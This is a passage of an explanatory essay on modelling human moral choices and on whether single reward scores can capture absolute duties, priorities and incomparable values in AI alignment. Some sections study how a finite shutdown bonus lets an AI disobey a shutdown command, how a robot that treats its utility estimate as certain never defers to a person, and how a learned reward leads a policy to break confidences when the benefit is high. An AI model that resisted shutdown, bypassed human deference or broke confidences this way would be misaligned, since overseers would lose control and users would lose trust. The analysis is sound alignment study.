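A fixed weight makes the second dependent count for as much as the first. Someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents is using a threshold, which no value of $w_1$ can represent. The usual remedy is to replace each weight with a curve learned from data. The utility becomes $h_1(\text{dependents}) + h_2(\text{decades}) + h_3(\text{drinks})$, which statisticians call a generalised additive model. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson et al., 2021) did something similar for choices between gambles. It kept expected utility theory's rule of multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability, and used a neural network to learn the utility curve.

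Using a separate curve for each feature does not capture interactions, in which the importance of one feature depends on another. Suppose someone considers life expectancy only for patients without dependents. A sum of separate curves cannot represent this, because going from one decade of extra life to three adds the same amount to a patient's utility whether or not the patient has dependents.

Other rules depend on how the two patients compare. A person may ignore waiting time when both patients have waited about equally long. A utility function that scores one patient at a time cannot represent this rule, because each score depends only on that patient's features.

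### A sum of lives, with two duties added

The largest test of simple forms on moral judgments used the Moral Machine data. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted each model to about 80% of the distinct dilemmas and measured how often it predicted people's choices in the remaining dilemmas.

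Their "utilitarian" model gave each of 20 types of character, from a girl to a dog, a utility and added these up for each group. Their "deontological" model ignored who the characters were. It penalised a group if saving it required the car to swerve, and again if its members were crossing illegally. A hybrid model combined the utilities and penalties in one sum, so enough lives could outweigh a penalty. For comparison, the researchers trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters on the same description of each dilemma.

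| Model | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Two duties only | 0.630 |
| Summed utilities of the characters | 0.719 |
| Hybrid of the two | 0.756 |
| Hybrid with six contrasts between groups, such as humans against animals | 0.760 |
| Further contrasts added | 0.764 |
| Two-way combinations added | 0.764 |
| Three-way combinations added | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |

The hybrid model, which has 22 parameters, came within 1.2 percentage points of the network's accuracy. The simple models were more accurate on small samples, and the network overtook them as the data grew. No model could be perfectly accurate, because different people gave different answers to the same dilemma. A lookup table containing the majority answer to every dilemma reached an accuracy of 0.804, which is an overestimate because the researchers tested the table on the same data they used to fill it.

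### Repairing a model where a network disagrees with it

The network's small lead meant that some of the hybrid model's errors were systematic. Such errors are usually found by looking for the largest differences between predictions and data, but with millions of distinct dilemmas, many of these differences are flukes. The hybrid model's largest error was for a dilemma in which a car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. In the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents let the car kill the people, while the model predicted 11.5%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents did so. It is therefore likely that the model was about right and the data for that one dilemma were wrong.

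Their method, scientific regret minimization, compares the simple model with the network instead of with the data. Let $f$ be the true pattern of choices, $g$ the simple model's prediction, $\hat f$ the network's prediction, and $y = f + \varepsilon$ the observed choices, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The average squared gap between the simple model and the data is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] + \sigma^2,$$

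while the gap between the simple model and the network is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-g)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)(\hat f-f)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big].$$

Both expressions contain the simple model's true error, $f-g$. The network is the better guide to that error when the terms involving its own mistakes, $\hat f - f$, add up to less than $\sigma^2$. Nobody can check this directly because $f$ is unknown, so the researchers assumed the condition held once the network predicted better than the simple model.

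The hybrid model's predictions differed most from the network's when the car was heading for a person who was crossing illegally and could swerve to hit an animal that was crossing legally. In the five cases with the largest gaps, the hybrid model predicted that between 64% and 75% of respondents would kill the person. The network predicted 22% to 33%, and the true figures were 20% to 37%. The hybrid model added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and together they outweighed the difference in utility between a person and an animal. Most respondents evidently did not let these penalties decide whether a human or an animal should die.

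The researchers therefore added a separate rule that favours humans in choices between humans and animals. They noticed a similar problem in choices between young and old people, and added all six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the scenarios. Three more rounds produced further contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and combinations of these with the crossing signal and the direction of the car. After the fourth round, the repaired model was as accurate as the network, and every term still had a readable label.

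The weights in the final model have readable labels, but not all of them are meaningful on their own. A man has a utility of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, so anyone who read only the list of utilities would conclude that respondents valued men and dogs about equally. The priority of people over animals now comes almost entirely from the separate rule, which has a weight of 1.034, and from terms that adjust it for the signal and the car's direction. The model also departs from the standard form in another way. Its contrasts depend on which groups are being compared, so it need not give each option a single score that holds in every comparison.

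A more mechanical search was much less successful. The researchers gave a Bayesian model the hybrid's features and all their two-way and three-way interactions, then repeatedly discarded those that did not clearly matter. This reduced 1,562 features to 181 and brought accuracy to 0.758, a smaller improvement than the hybrid model made in its first round of repairs. A contrast such as young against old depends on the whole make-up of both groups, so the researchers estimated that expressing one would take at least a twenty-way interaction.

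The repairs depended on people looking through the errors and thinking of a rule. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, gave this job to a language model. Their data came from people choosing between two fictitious products, each approved or rejected by four experts of differing reliability. A large model trained on many psychology experiments replaced the neural network. The language model Qwen3-32B read the simple model's code and the choices that model had failed to predict, then rewrote the code. Within five rounds, the best rewritten model fitted people's choices slightly better than the large model did. The task had no moral content, though. Agrawal and colleagues valued the human step partly because it keeps out features that predict well but have no psychological meaning. In moral cases, it also gives someone the chance to object to a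 rule before a system adopts it.

### Criminals, children and the benefit of the doubt

Agrawal and colleagues tested three patterns from the later rounds in new experiments. They recruited 2,086 people online and registered their predictions in advance.

The rule that favours humans over animals needed an exception, because the model made large errors when the human was a criminal. In the first experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and a man. They saved an ordinary man, an old man or a homeless man in 79% to 91% of cases, depending on the crossing signal and the direction of the car, and a criminal in 63% to 78%. The figures were lower in the Moral Machine data, at 61% to 85% for the first three and 37% to 56% for the criminal. The researchers call this dehumanization. Retribution could also play a part, but they argue that the low utility the model already assigned to criminals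 accounts for it.

The second experiment concerned children who cross illegally. Suppose people choose between a boy and an old man, and then a man joins each side. Under an additive utility function the newcomers cancel out and nothing should change. When the children's side crossed legally and the car was heading for it, 88% of Moral Machine visitors did save the younger side in both versions. When it crossed illegally, 64% saved the boy on his own but only 52% saved the boy and the man. Respondents seem to have excused children for breaking the law, but not a group that included an adult. Three of the four effects that the researchers predicted were statistically significant in the new experiment, though they were smaller, at 5 to 8 percentage points. (The supplementary table for this experiment shows the effect in the opposite direction from the text, apparently because someone swapped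 two column headings.)

The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal, so respondents could not tell who was crossing legally. If the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, whom respondents tended to favour, they saved that person about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases. If it was heading for a man or a large person, respondents saved that person only 14% to 19% of the time, compared with an average of 25% to 27%. They treated the less favoured person almost as if that person had broken the law. The researchers suggest that people may have decided whom to save first and then interpreted the ambiguous situation to justify their choice.

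These results show that overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a model has learned a particular rule. Where people split 70 to 30 and a model picks the wrong side, it is right 30% of the time instead of 70%. If such dilemmas make up 1% of the data, correcting all of them raises overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. The hybrid model's accuracy rose by the same amount when all six contrasts were added, including the rule that human lives come before those of animals. A developer who compared the two models by accuracy alone could easily decide that the simpler one was good enough, and deploy a system that would kill jaywalkers to save cats.

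Greater flexibility does not settle which of the recovered patterns a system should follow. All three improved prediction, but they differ greatly as moral principles. Many legal systems hold children less responsible for what they do. It is much harder to defend giving athletes the benefit of the doubt and denying it to large people, and when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, most people chose it for both sex and fitness. *How does the method change what we measure?*, which compares virtual-reality and text versions of such dilemmas, argues that these studies can show where intuitive judgments conflict with moral theory and regulation, though they are not blueprints for cars. The network contained all these patterns without labelling any of them, so someone must first turn them into rules that people can read before they can be used in this way.

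### The rules people say they use

The Moral Machine recorded people's choices but not their reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney and why. Each participant said which facts about patients mattered, judged three pairs of patients described by six features, and explained each decision.

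Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Several considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One said the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and did not want to compare the two cases. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

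Participants also described interactions. Two said a patient's children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. Another gave more weight to waiting time in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients in the third were closer on everything else. A fourth dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small to matter compared with a larger difference in life expectancy. The last two rules depend on the differences between patients, so a model that scores each patient separately cannot represent them.

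When the features favored different patients, some participants decided by a single feature. For the same pair, one chose the patient who would live longer and another chose the patient who had waited longer. Others awarded points. One participant gave three points to one patient and two to the other, then checked that the most important features were among the three. Such shortcuts are called heuristics, rules that make a decision easier by ignoring some of the information. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that weighting features and adding them up was closest to their own, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much.

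These accounts are limited evidence. Each participant judged only three pairs, too few to check whether they followed the rules they described. Four changed their minds about something during the interview, and some confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people can report on how they make non-moral choices. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, where each option had nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain heuristics. The researchers compared these reports with models fitted to each person's choices. The full weighted sum best described only 40% of participants, and the rest used some simplification. Reported weights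 matched the fitted ones well, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Reports about heuristics were much more weakly related to the fitted models, with standardised coefficients of 0.22 to 0.27. If moral choices are similar, interviews are a better guide to what people care about than to how they combine those considerations.

### Editing each feature, then adding up

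*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, builds a model based on the interview findings. The model divides a decision into two stages. The person first edits each feature, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less credit to each additional year. A fixed rule then combines the edited features and compares the two options. The model learns the edits separately for each person.

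The researchers derive this form from axioms, most of which are easy to state in words:

- The order in which the two options appear makes no difference.
- The probability of choosing A over B and the probability of choosing B over C are enough to calculate the probability of choosing A over C.
- If two features of an option change at once, the effect follows from the effects of changing each alone. In a weaker version, this holds only while certain "context" features stay the same.

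There is also a technical condition that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs in some comparison. With the weaker version of the last axiom, the result is

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i h_i^{c(x)}(x_i) - \sum_i h_i^{c(y)}(y_i)\Big),$$

where $h_i$ is the editing curve for feature $i$ and $c(x)$ stands for the context features of option $x$. The curve for life expectancy can therefore differ between patients with and without dependents. Here $\sigma$ can be any suitable S-shaped curve, though Luce's choice axiom would again make it the logistic one.

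Cousins and colleagues describe the axiom about A, B and C as weaker than assuming a single underlying utility function, which is true of the axiom alone. Together with the rule about order and the technical condition, however, they prove that it implies such a function. The two-stage model therefore gives each option one score, as a weighted sum does, although it combines features much more flexibly. It can represent the threshold on dependents from the interviews, but not the choices of the participant who disregarded a small difference in waiting time.

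The researchers fitted the model to kidney judgments from an earlier study of how stable such judgments are over time. The study had 15 participants in its first part and 40 in its second, and each participant made several hundred choices. For one participant, P4, the editing curves in the fitted model show that dependents and alcohol mattered most, and past crimes hardly at all. The step from no dependents to one was much larger than the step from one to two, and extra decades of life counted only for patients without dependents. Logistic regression recovered the importance of the features but neither the threshold nor the interaction. It still predicted 76% of P4's choices correctly, compared with 78% for the two-stage model.

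The averages across all participants are just as close. The simulated column refers to five artificial decision-makers that the researchers programmed to follow known heuristics.

| Model fitted to each person | Study one | Study two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, logistic link | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.90 (0.05) | 0.89 (0.10) |
| Logistic regression on feature differences | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.85 (0.07) |
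| Generalised additive model | 0.87 (0.09) | 0.84 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.08) |
| Neural network classifier | 0.89 (0.05) | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.87 (0.08) |
| Decision tree | 0.83 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.06) | 0.82 (0.11) |
| "Bradley-Terry" baseline | 0.90 (0.06) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.77 (0.06) |

Most of the differences, including all those between the two-stage model and logistic regression, are smaller than one standard deviation (in brackets). The standard deviation is a crude standard here, because every model was tested on the same people and a person-by-person comparison could detect smaller differences. But Cousins and colleagues describe the two models' accuracy as comparable for every real participant.

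The Bradley-Terry baseline in the bottom row, which performed poorly in study two, used a two-layer neural network to score each patient. Logistic regression on feature differences is also a Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum as its utility function, and it reached 0.89 on the same data. The two-stage model with a logistic link is another. The neural network could in principle have learned the same weighted sum as logistic regression, so the likely cause of its poor result is the training procedure or the shortage of data, since it had only about 230 choices per person to learn from. The result illustrates the risks of fitting a flexible utility function to a small sample and is not evidence against the link function.

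### What accurate prediction leaves open

The simulated decision-makers are useful because their rules are known. The first gave a patient one point for having any dependents, one for having waited more than six years, and one for gaining more years of life than the other patient, plus some random noise. Logistic regression, which contains no thresholds, predicted 74% of this decision-maker's choices. The two-stage model predicted 76% and recovered both thresholds, so modeling the process incorrectly lowered accuracy by two percentage points.

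Even the better model could not match the decision rule exactly, because the rule gives the point for life expectancy to whichever patient gains more, however small the margin, and no score computed for a single patient can reproduce that. Another simulated decision-maker used only comparisons of this kind, counting how many features favoured each patient. It was the only one of the five for which the two-stage model did not outperform both logistic regression and the neural network classifier.

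Predictive accuracy is better evidence that a model is wrong than that it is right. If a network predicts new choices that a simple model gets wrong, the simple model is missing something that affects people's decisions. But two models that predict equally well may still describe different ways of deciding. In Binz and colleagues' task, for example, a person choosing between products based on experts' ratings might use "take the best", a heuristic that follows the most reliable expert who prefers one product and ignores everybody else. Binz and colleagues wrote this heuristic as a weighted sum with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Each weight exceeds the total of those after it, so the sum always favours the same product as the heuristic, even though the person never adds anything up.

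With a logistic link, the two accounts differ in one respect. The sum implies that people will be less sure when the three other experts contradict the best one, because the gap in utility is then only 0.125, while someone who stops at the best expert should be equally sure in every case. An experimenter could look for this difference by repeating those choices, since random test cases would mostly miss it.

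Weighted sums are also hard to outperform for reasons that have little to do with psychology. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, found that sums predict outcomes such as graduate students' grades well even when every feature has the same weight. A model can therefore predict accurately even if no one weighs the features that way.

A model can estimate the correct weight for a feature even when we don't know why people give it that weight. Participants in Keswani and colleagues' study had at least three reasons for favouring patients who had waited longer for a kidney: their need was more urgent, they had suffered longer on dialysis, or it was simply their turn. If a new form of dialysis removed the suffering, people who had cared about suffering would stop giving weight to waiting time, while people who believed in the queue would not. Their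 earlier choices could have been identical, in which case a model fitted to those choices would make the same prediction for both groups. Similarly, some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because they doubted that the patient would look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. These two groups would disagree about a patient who had been sober for ten years.

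Researchers can get better evidence about people's reasons by designing cases that separate the possible explanations, as Agrawal and colleagues did when they added an adult to each side, and by showing people the rule a model has attributed to them. Cousins and colleagues say that such studies with users still need to be done. They also leave open whether a system should copy how people actually decide or how they think they should decide. P4 could look at the fitted curves and say whether a second child ought to count for so little. If P4 said no, the model might have inferred the wrong rule from P4's choices, or P4 might have been following a rule they would reject on seeing it written down.

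## Whether one score can represent duties, priorities and incomparable values

"Take the best" fits into a weighted sum because each expert in that experiment gave only a yes or a no. Many people also rank moral considerations in order of priority, but harms and benefits come in degrees and may have no upper limit, so it is less obvious that one number can represent the order. This is part of a wider argument against single scores, which has three premises:

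- Some considerations have lexicographic priority, meaning that no amount of a lower one makes up for a loss of a higher one, or they act as constraints that rule options out.
- Some options are incomparable.
- A preference shows which option someone favoured but not why.

The mathematics partly supports the view that a reward model loses moral structure whenever it gives each answer a single number, however large its neural network. Critics who hold this view often overestimate that support.

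### Which rankings have a score

Suppose a ranking of finitely many options is complete (of any two options, one is at least as good as the other) and transitive. We can then score each option by counting how many options it is at least as good as, including itself:

$$u(x) = \#\{z : x \succeq z\}$$

For a finite set of options, the score $u(x)$ can be the number of options that $x$ is at least as good as. If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then by transitivity it is at least as good as everything $y$ is, so $u(x) \geq u(y)$. If $x$ is strictly better, its count also includes $x$ itself, which $y$'s count does not, so $u(x) > u(y)$. One score can therefore represent even a ranking in which honesty always comes before helpfulness.

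Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical score can represent some rankings of continuous quantities. Let each option be a pair $(a,b)$ of numbers between 0 and 1. The option with more $a$ is better, and $b$ matters only when the values of $a$ are equal. Suppose a score represented this order. For every $a$, the option $(a,1)$ would score higher than $(a,0)$, and the gap between their scores would contain a rational number. If $a$ is larger than $a'$, then $(a,0)$ is better than $(a',1)$, so the gap for $a$ would lie entirely above the gap for $a'$. The gaps would therefore not overlap, and each would contain a different rational number. But there are uncountably many values of $a$ and only countably many rational numbers, so no such score exists.

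A single score can always represent strict priorities among finitely many options, and reward models only face finitely many because computers store numbers to finite precision. The score may have to be very steep, though. With three ranked considerations of 1,000 levels each, a weighted sum needs weights of about 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000.

Debreu's proof also requires the higher consideration to come in a continuum of degrees, and many duties have only two. An adviser either keeps a confidence or breaks it. Let $k$ be 1 if an answer keeps the confidence and 0 if it breaks it, and let $b \geq 0$ be the benefit it brings. The score

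$$u = k + \frac{b}{1+b}$$

puts every answer that keeps the confidence above every answer that breaks it, because the second term never reaches 1. More benefit still improves an answer. A single score can therefore represent an absolute duty, at least when the outcomes are certain. A score that adds up benefits without limit and subtracts a fixed penalty cannot.

### A penalty that runs out

Suppose annotators believe that an assistant should never break a confidence. In the training comparisons, the benefit of breaking one is spread evenly between 0 and 5 units. At every level of benefit, the annotators choose the answer that keeps the confidence in 99% of comparisons and choose the other by mistake in 1%. The developer fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each unit of benefit adds 1 to the score and breaking a confidence subtracts a penalty $\lambda$. The best-fitting penalty is about 8.

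| Benefit of breaking the confidence | Score gap in favour of keeping it | Predicted share who prefer keeping it | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 99.97% | 99% |
| 5 (top of the training range) | 3 | 95% | 99% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% | 99% |
| 12 | −4 | 2% | 99% |

The model always ranks the two answers correctly within the training range, so a test on similar cases would find no errors. At a benefit of 12, it ranks them incorrectly. If the developer trains a policy on this score with $\beta = 0.1$ and a neutral starting model, the odds in favour of breaking the confidence are $e^{40}$ to 1.

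More comparisons from the same range would not help much, because an absolute duty and a very large but finite penalty for breaking it lead to nearly the same choices there. A neural network could learn the annotators' flat 99%, but its predictions for a benefit of 12 would depend more on its architecture and training than on the annotators' choices.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse the same difficulty for an AI system that must obey a command to shut down. If the value of obeying does not depend on the system's task, and the value of the task does not depend on the command, the utility is the sum of the two values. For the system always to obey, the bonus for obeying must exceed the largest possible gain from disobeying, so it must grow with the number of tasks. In the example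 above, three tasks worth 4 units each would outweigh the penalty of 8. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 2, so good and bad ways of doing the task would have the same utility.

One solution is to score obedience and the task separately, and to compare task scores only when obedience scores are tied. Such a utility is non-Archimedean, which means that no gain in the task score can make up for a lower obedience score.

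Not every firm duty needs this treatment. Most people would reveal a secret to save a life, so a finite penalty is the right way to represent their duty to keep secrets, but ordinary comparisons don't show how large that penalty is.

### Weighted sums are only one kind of score

Critics of single scores often have weighted sums in mind. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that a reward of the form $R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ lets a high score on one value mask a severe violation of another, and that such sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose three answers score $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.4, 0.4)$ on helpfulness and safety. With weights that add up to 1, the compromise always scores 0.4 and the better of the two extremes scores at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the compromise, even if everyone would prefer it.

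Both objections are correct for weighted sums. But a single score equal to the lower of the two numbers gives the compromise 0.4 and the extremes 0. A neural reward model can learn such a rule if its training comparisons include enough of these cases. Bao and colleagues also tested four current language models on 91 prompts involving conflicting values, disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly. They did not compare these models with any trained on several separate rewards, so the result doesn't show that using a single score caused the failures.

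### Absolute priority under uncertainty

Lexicographic priority is hardest to defend when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot for which "do not kill" ranks above everything else. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so the robot could never fetch coffee by car. They argue a shutdown command is more manageable because its meaning is fairly clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot.

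Expected utility theory rules out absolute priority through its continuity axiom. The axiom, as stated in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), requires that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be keeping a confidence and helping the user, B keeping it without helping, and C breaking it. If the duty to keep it is absolute, a gamble with any chance of C is worse than B, while A for certain is better than B. No gamble between A and C is then exactly as good as B, so no score can represent these preferences by its expected value, even with only three outcomes.

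Suppose the score is $k + b/(1+b)$, the help in A is worth $b = 1$, and C brings no benefit. Then A, B and C score 1.5, 1 and 0. A system that maximises the expected score would try to help even if doing so carried up to a one-in-three chance of breaking the confidence. Multiplying $k$ by 100 lowers the acceptable risk to about 0.5%, but no finite multiplier brings it to zero.

Defenders of scalar reward can reasonably reply that we shouldn't aim for zero risk. Anyone who drives, prescribes medicine or gives advice accepts small risks to things they consider very important, and a score makes explicit how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit. One alternative is to forbid only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. But if the limit is 1%, two actions with a 0.9% risk each are acceptable separately but not together, so what is allowed depends on how someone divides up the decision.

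### Options that a score cannot leave unranked

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the case to explain the small-improvement argument, which the philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang made prominent. Suppose the student prefers neither option. Now improve one of them slightly, so that he could contribute a little more to the war. If the options had been equally good, this would settle the matter. If he still has no preference, they were not equally good, and since neither was better, they were incomparable. (Chang prefers to say that such options are "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.)

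A single score cannot reproduce this pattern. If neither option has the higher score, then $u(A) = u(B)$. Any improvement to $A$ then breaks the tie, because $u(A^+) > u(A) = u(B)$. Representing the student's view takes at least two scores, with one option better than another only if it scores at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one.

It is much harder to tell from choices whether anyone has such preferences. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person with two utility functions who is forced to choose, and who weighs the two differently on each occasion. If A's advantages on the two values are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the average weight on the first value is $t$, and the weight varies with standard deviation $\tau$, then

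$$P(A \succ B) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\Delta_1 + (1-t)\,\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. Let $t = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.1$, and suppose A is ahead by 1 on one value and behind by 1 on the other. The person picks A half the time. If A improves by 0.05 on the first value, the share rises to 55%. Now take someone with a single utility function who is indifferent between A and B and values the improvement at 0.2. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% and then 55% for this person too. It would take nearly 800 repetitions of the choice to detect the change reliably, and the result still wouldn't show which account was true.

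An explicit "I can't choose" doesn't show that the options are incomparable. Someone who thinks one option is much better, but doesn't know which, could say the same and would also be unmoved by a small improvement to one of them. Wang reports that most philosophers in the field think the student's difficulty lies in the values themselves, so it would remain even if he could foresee every consequence. A minority, called epistemicists, believe such choices are hard only because we don't know how the options compare. The student would give the same answers whichever view is right.

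Misreading a person's wavering as error could affect whether a system accepts supervision. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot can act, do nothing or let a person decide. If it treats its estimate of the person's utility as certain and their wavering as error, it never defers, because it expects to do better by deciding alone. The researchers conclude that training on forced choices is "flawed from the start". Their theorem doesn't support so strong a claim, since a robot that tracks its own uncertainty may still defer to someone who seems error-prone.

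### Whether an agent must rank everything in the end

The main defence of the single score is that a system has to act, and its actions will imply some trade-off even if nobody specified one. Expected utility theory makes this precise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the expected value of a utility function can rank gambles in order of preference exactly when the preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy independence. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a mix of A and C to a mix of B and C, when the chance of C is the same in both.

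In reinforcement learning, the corresponding claim is the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues neither confirm nor refute it. They prove that a preference over sequences of events has such a reward exactly when it satisfies the four axioms and a fifth about time. The utility of a sequence that begins with step $t$ and continues with $h$ is then

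$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, discounts what follows. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a related result in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), where simply adding up rewards is enough only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the original four. These conditions on timing matter less for a reward model that scores whole answers, but completeness matters just as much.

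In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) credit the reward hypothesis with much of the field's success, but point out that anyone who writes down a reward function assumes that their goal satisfies all five axioms. Completeness requires a comparison even between a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or between happiness and justice. They recommend that designers check whether the axioms suit the goal and consider other ways of describing it.

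Some also argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because others could exploit them. Suppose an agent prefers $A^+$ to $A$ and finds $B$ incomparable to both. It could swap $A^+$ for $B$, then $B$ for $A$, and end up with something worse than it started with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution proposed by other researchers, in which the agent refuses any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. The agent can still accept $B$, but not $A$ afterwards. It avoids the loss without ranking $B$ against $A^+$ or $A$, although it has to remember what it gave up.

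A system that has to choose between two incomparable options therefore doesn't have to rank them. It can pick one at random, show the user both or ask which matters more. Random choice seems fine for Wang's example of a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but inappropriate for Sartre's student. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system with a complete ranking of careers, for example, would steer people towards the ones it scores highest before they had formed their own preferences. They accept that a utility function works well enough within a narrow task, where people are usually willing to make trade-offs, and that nobody yet knows how to build incomplete preferences into AI systems at scale.

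### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly to treating preferences as basic. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system needs to learn the values to handle new cases in ways people would endorse. "Preferable" is what philosophers call a thin concept, because it means only that something is better. "Honest" and "helpful" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate an action. The researchers propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates each option under several thick concepts, weighs the evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides, sometimes with an incomplete ranking.

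*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue for "thick models of value", which would represent values and norms in a structured form along with their justifications. The paper points out that a person who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Likewise, if two groups disagree about free speech, their rankings show the disagreement but not the arguments about truth-seeking or dignity that might resolve it. The paper also argues that plain written principles are not enough, because without an agreed structure for the text, a language model would have to interpret what counts as a value and how to apply it.

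Edelman and colleagues are right that a comparison doesn't record the reasons for a choice, as the kidney interviews showed. But this is mainly a limit of the data. Once better-designed comparisons or annotators' explanations reveal the reasons, a single score can depend on them. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone needs a theory of value to know which comparisons to collect. For example, to find out whether a person values integrity, one has to know to test whether they tell the truth when it is unkind.

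A total score for each action identifies the right one but discards the contribution of each duty. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, discuss a person who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child. The child's life outweighs the promise, but the person still owes the friend an apology because of the promise. A reward model could learn to give a higher score to saving the child and then apologising, but the number alone would not show why the apology was due. Knoks and Slavkovik also note that rewards come in degrees, as good and bad do, whereas an action is simply right or wrong. One can define the right action as the one the best policy takes, but then an action is wrong whenever a slightly better one exists.

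No one has yet shown that thick models do better. Edelman and colleagues describe them as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Using these models would also require someone to say what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate love, responsibility and community from tastes, fads and addictions, but people will disagree about where some of those lines fall.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences to represent values, while 9% relied on principles. About 87% used utility maximisation, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. The sample probably exaggerates the dominance of preferences, because the researchers collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers, including Christiano and colleagues'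 work on learning from comparisons and the InstructGPT paper. Two readers scored each paper. They agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, with a kappa of 0.47 (a measure that discounts agreement by chance). Kappa was only 0.22 on whether a paper defined values, so the 79% figure is less certain.

### What each alternative leaves to the designer

Each technical alternative keeps something that a single score loses, and each needs decisions that the comparisons cannot supply.

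| Method | How it chooses | What someone must decide by hand |
|---|---|---|
| One score with a penalty | Highest total | The size of the penalty, or the range of cases used to learn it |
| Ordered rewards | Highest on the top consideration, with lower ones breaking ties | The order, and how close counts as a tie |
| Constrained optimisation | Highest reward among policies that stay within a limit | Which harms to limit, and the limit |
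| Vector rewards | Keeps every option that no other option beats across the board | The list of values, and who picks from what remains |
| "Incomparable" as an answer | Learns several scores from comparisons | The number of scores, and when annotators should use the answer |

Ordered rewards work best when the top consideration has a few distinct levels, such as obeyed or disobeyed. If the top consideration is a learned honesty score with many decimal places, two answers will almost never tie, so helpfulness will have almost no influence. Designers can treat close scores as tied, but this can produce cyclic preferences.

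Constrained optimisation looks for the policy with the highest expected reward $r$ whose expected cost $c$ stays below a limit $d$. A common method is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$$

while raising $\lambda$ whenever the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The developer no longer has to guess the penalty. But the limit applies to an average over the training prompts. A policy that may break confidences in 1% of 1,000 cases can break ten of them, and it gains most by choosing the ten with the largest benefits. On new prompts, where breaking a confidence may bring more benefit, nothing guarantees that the limit will hold.

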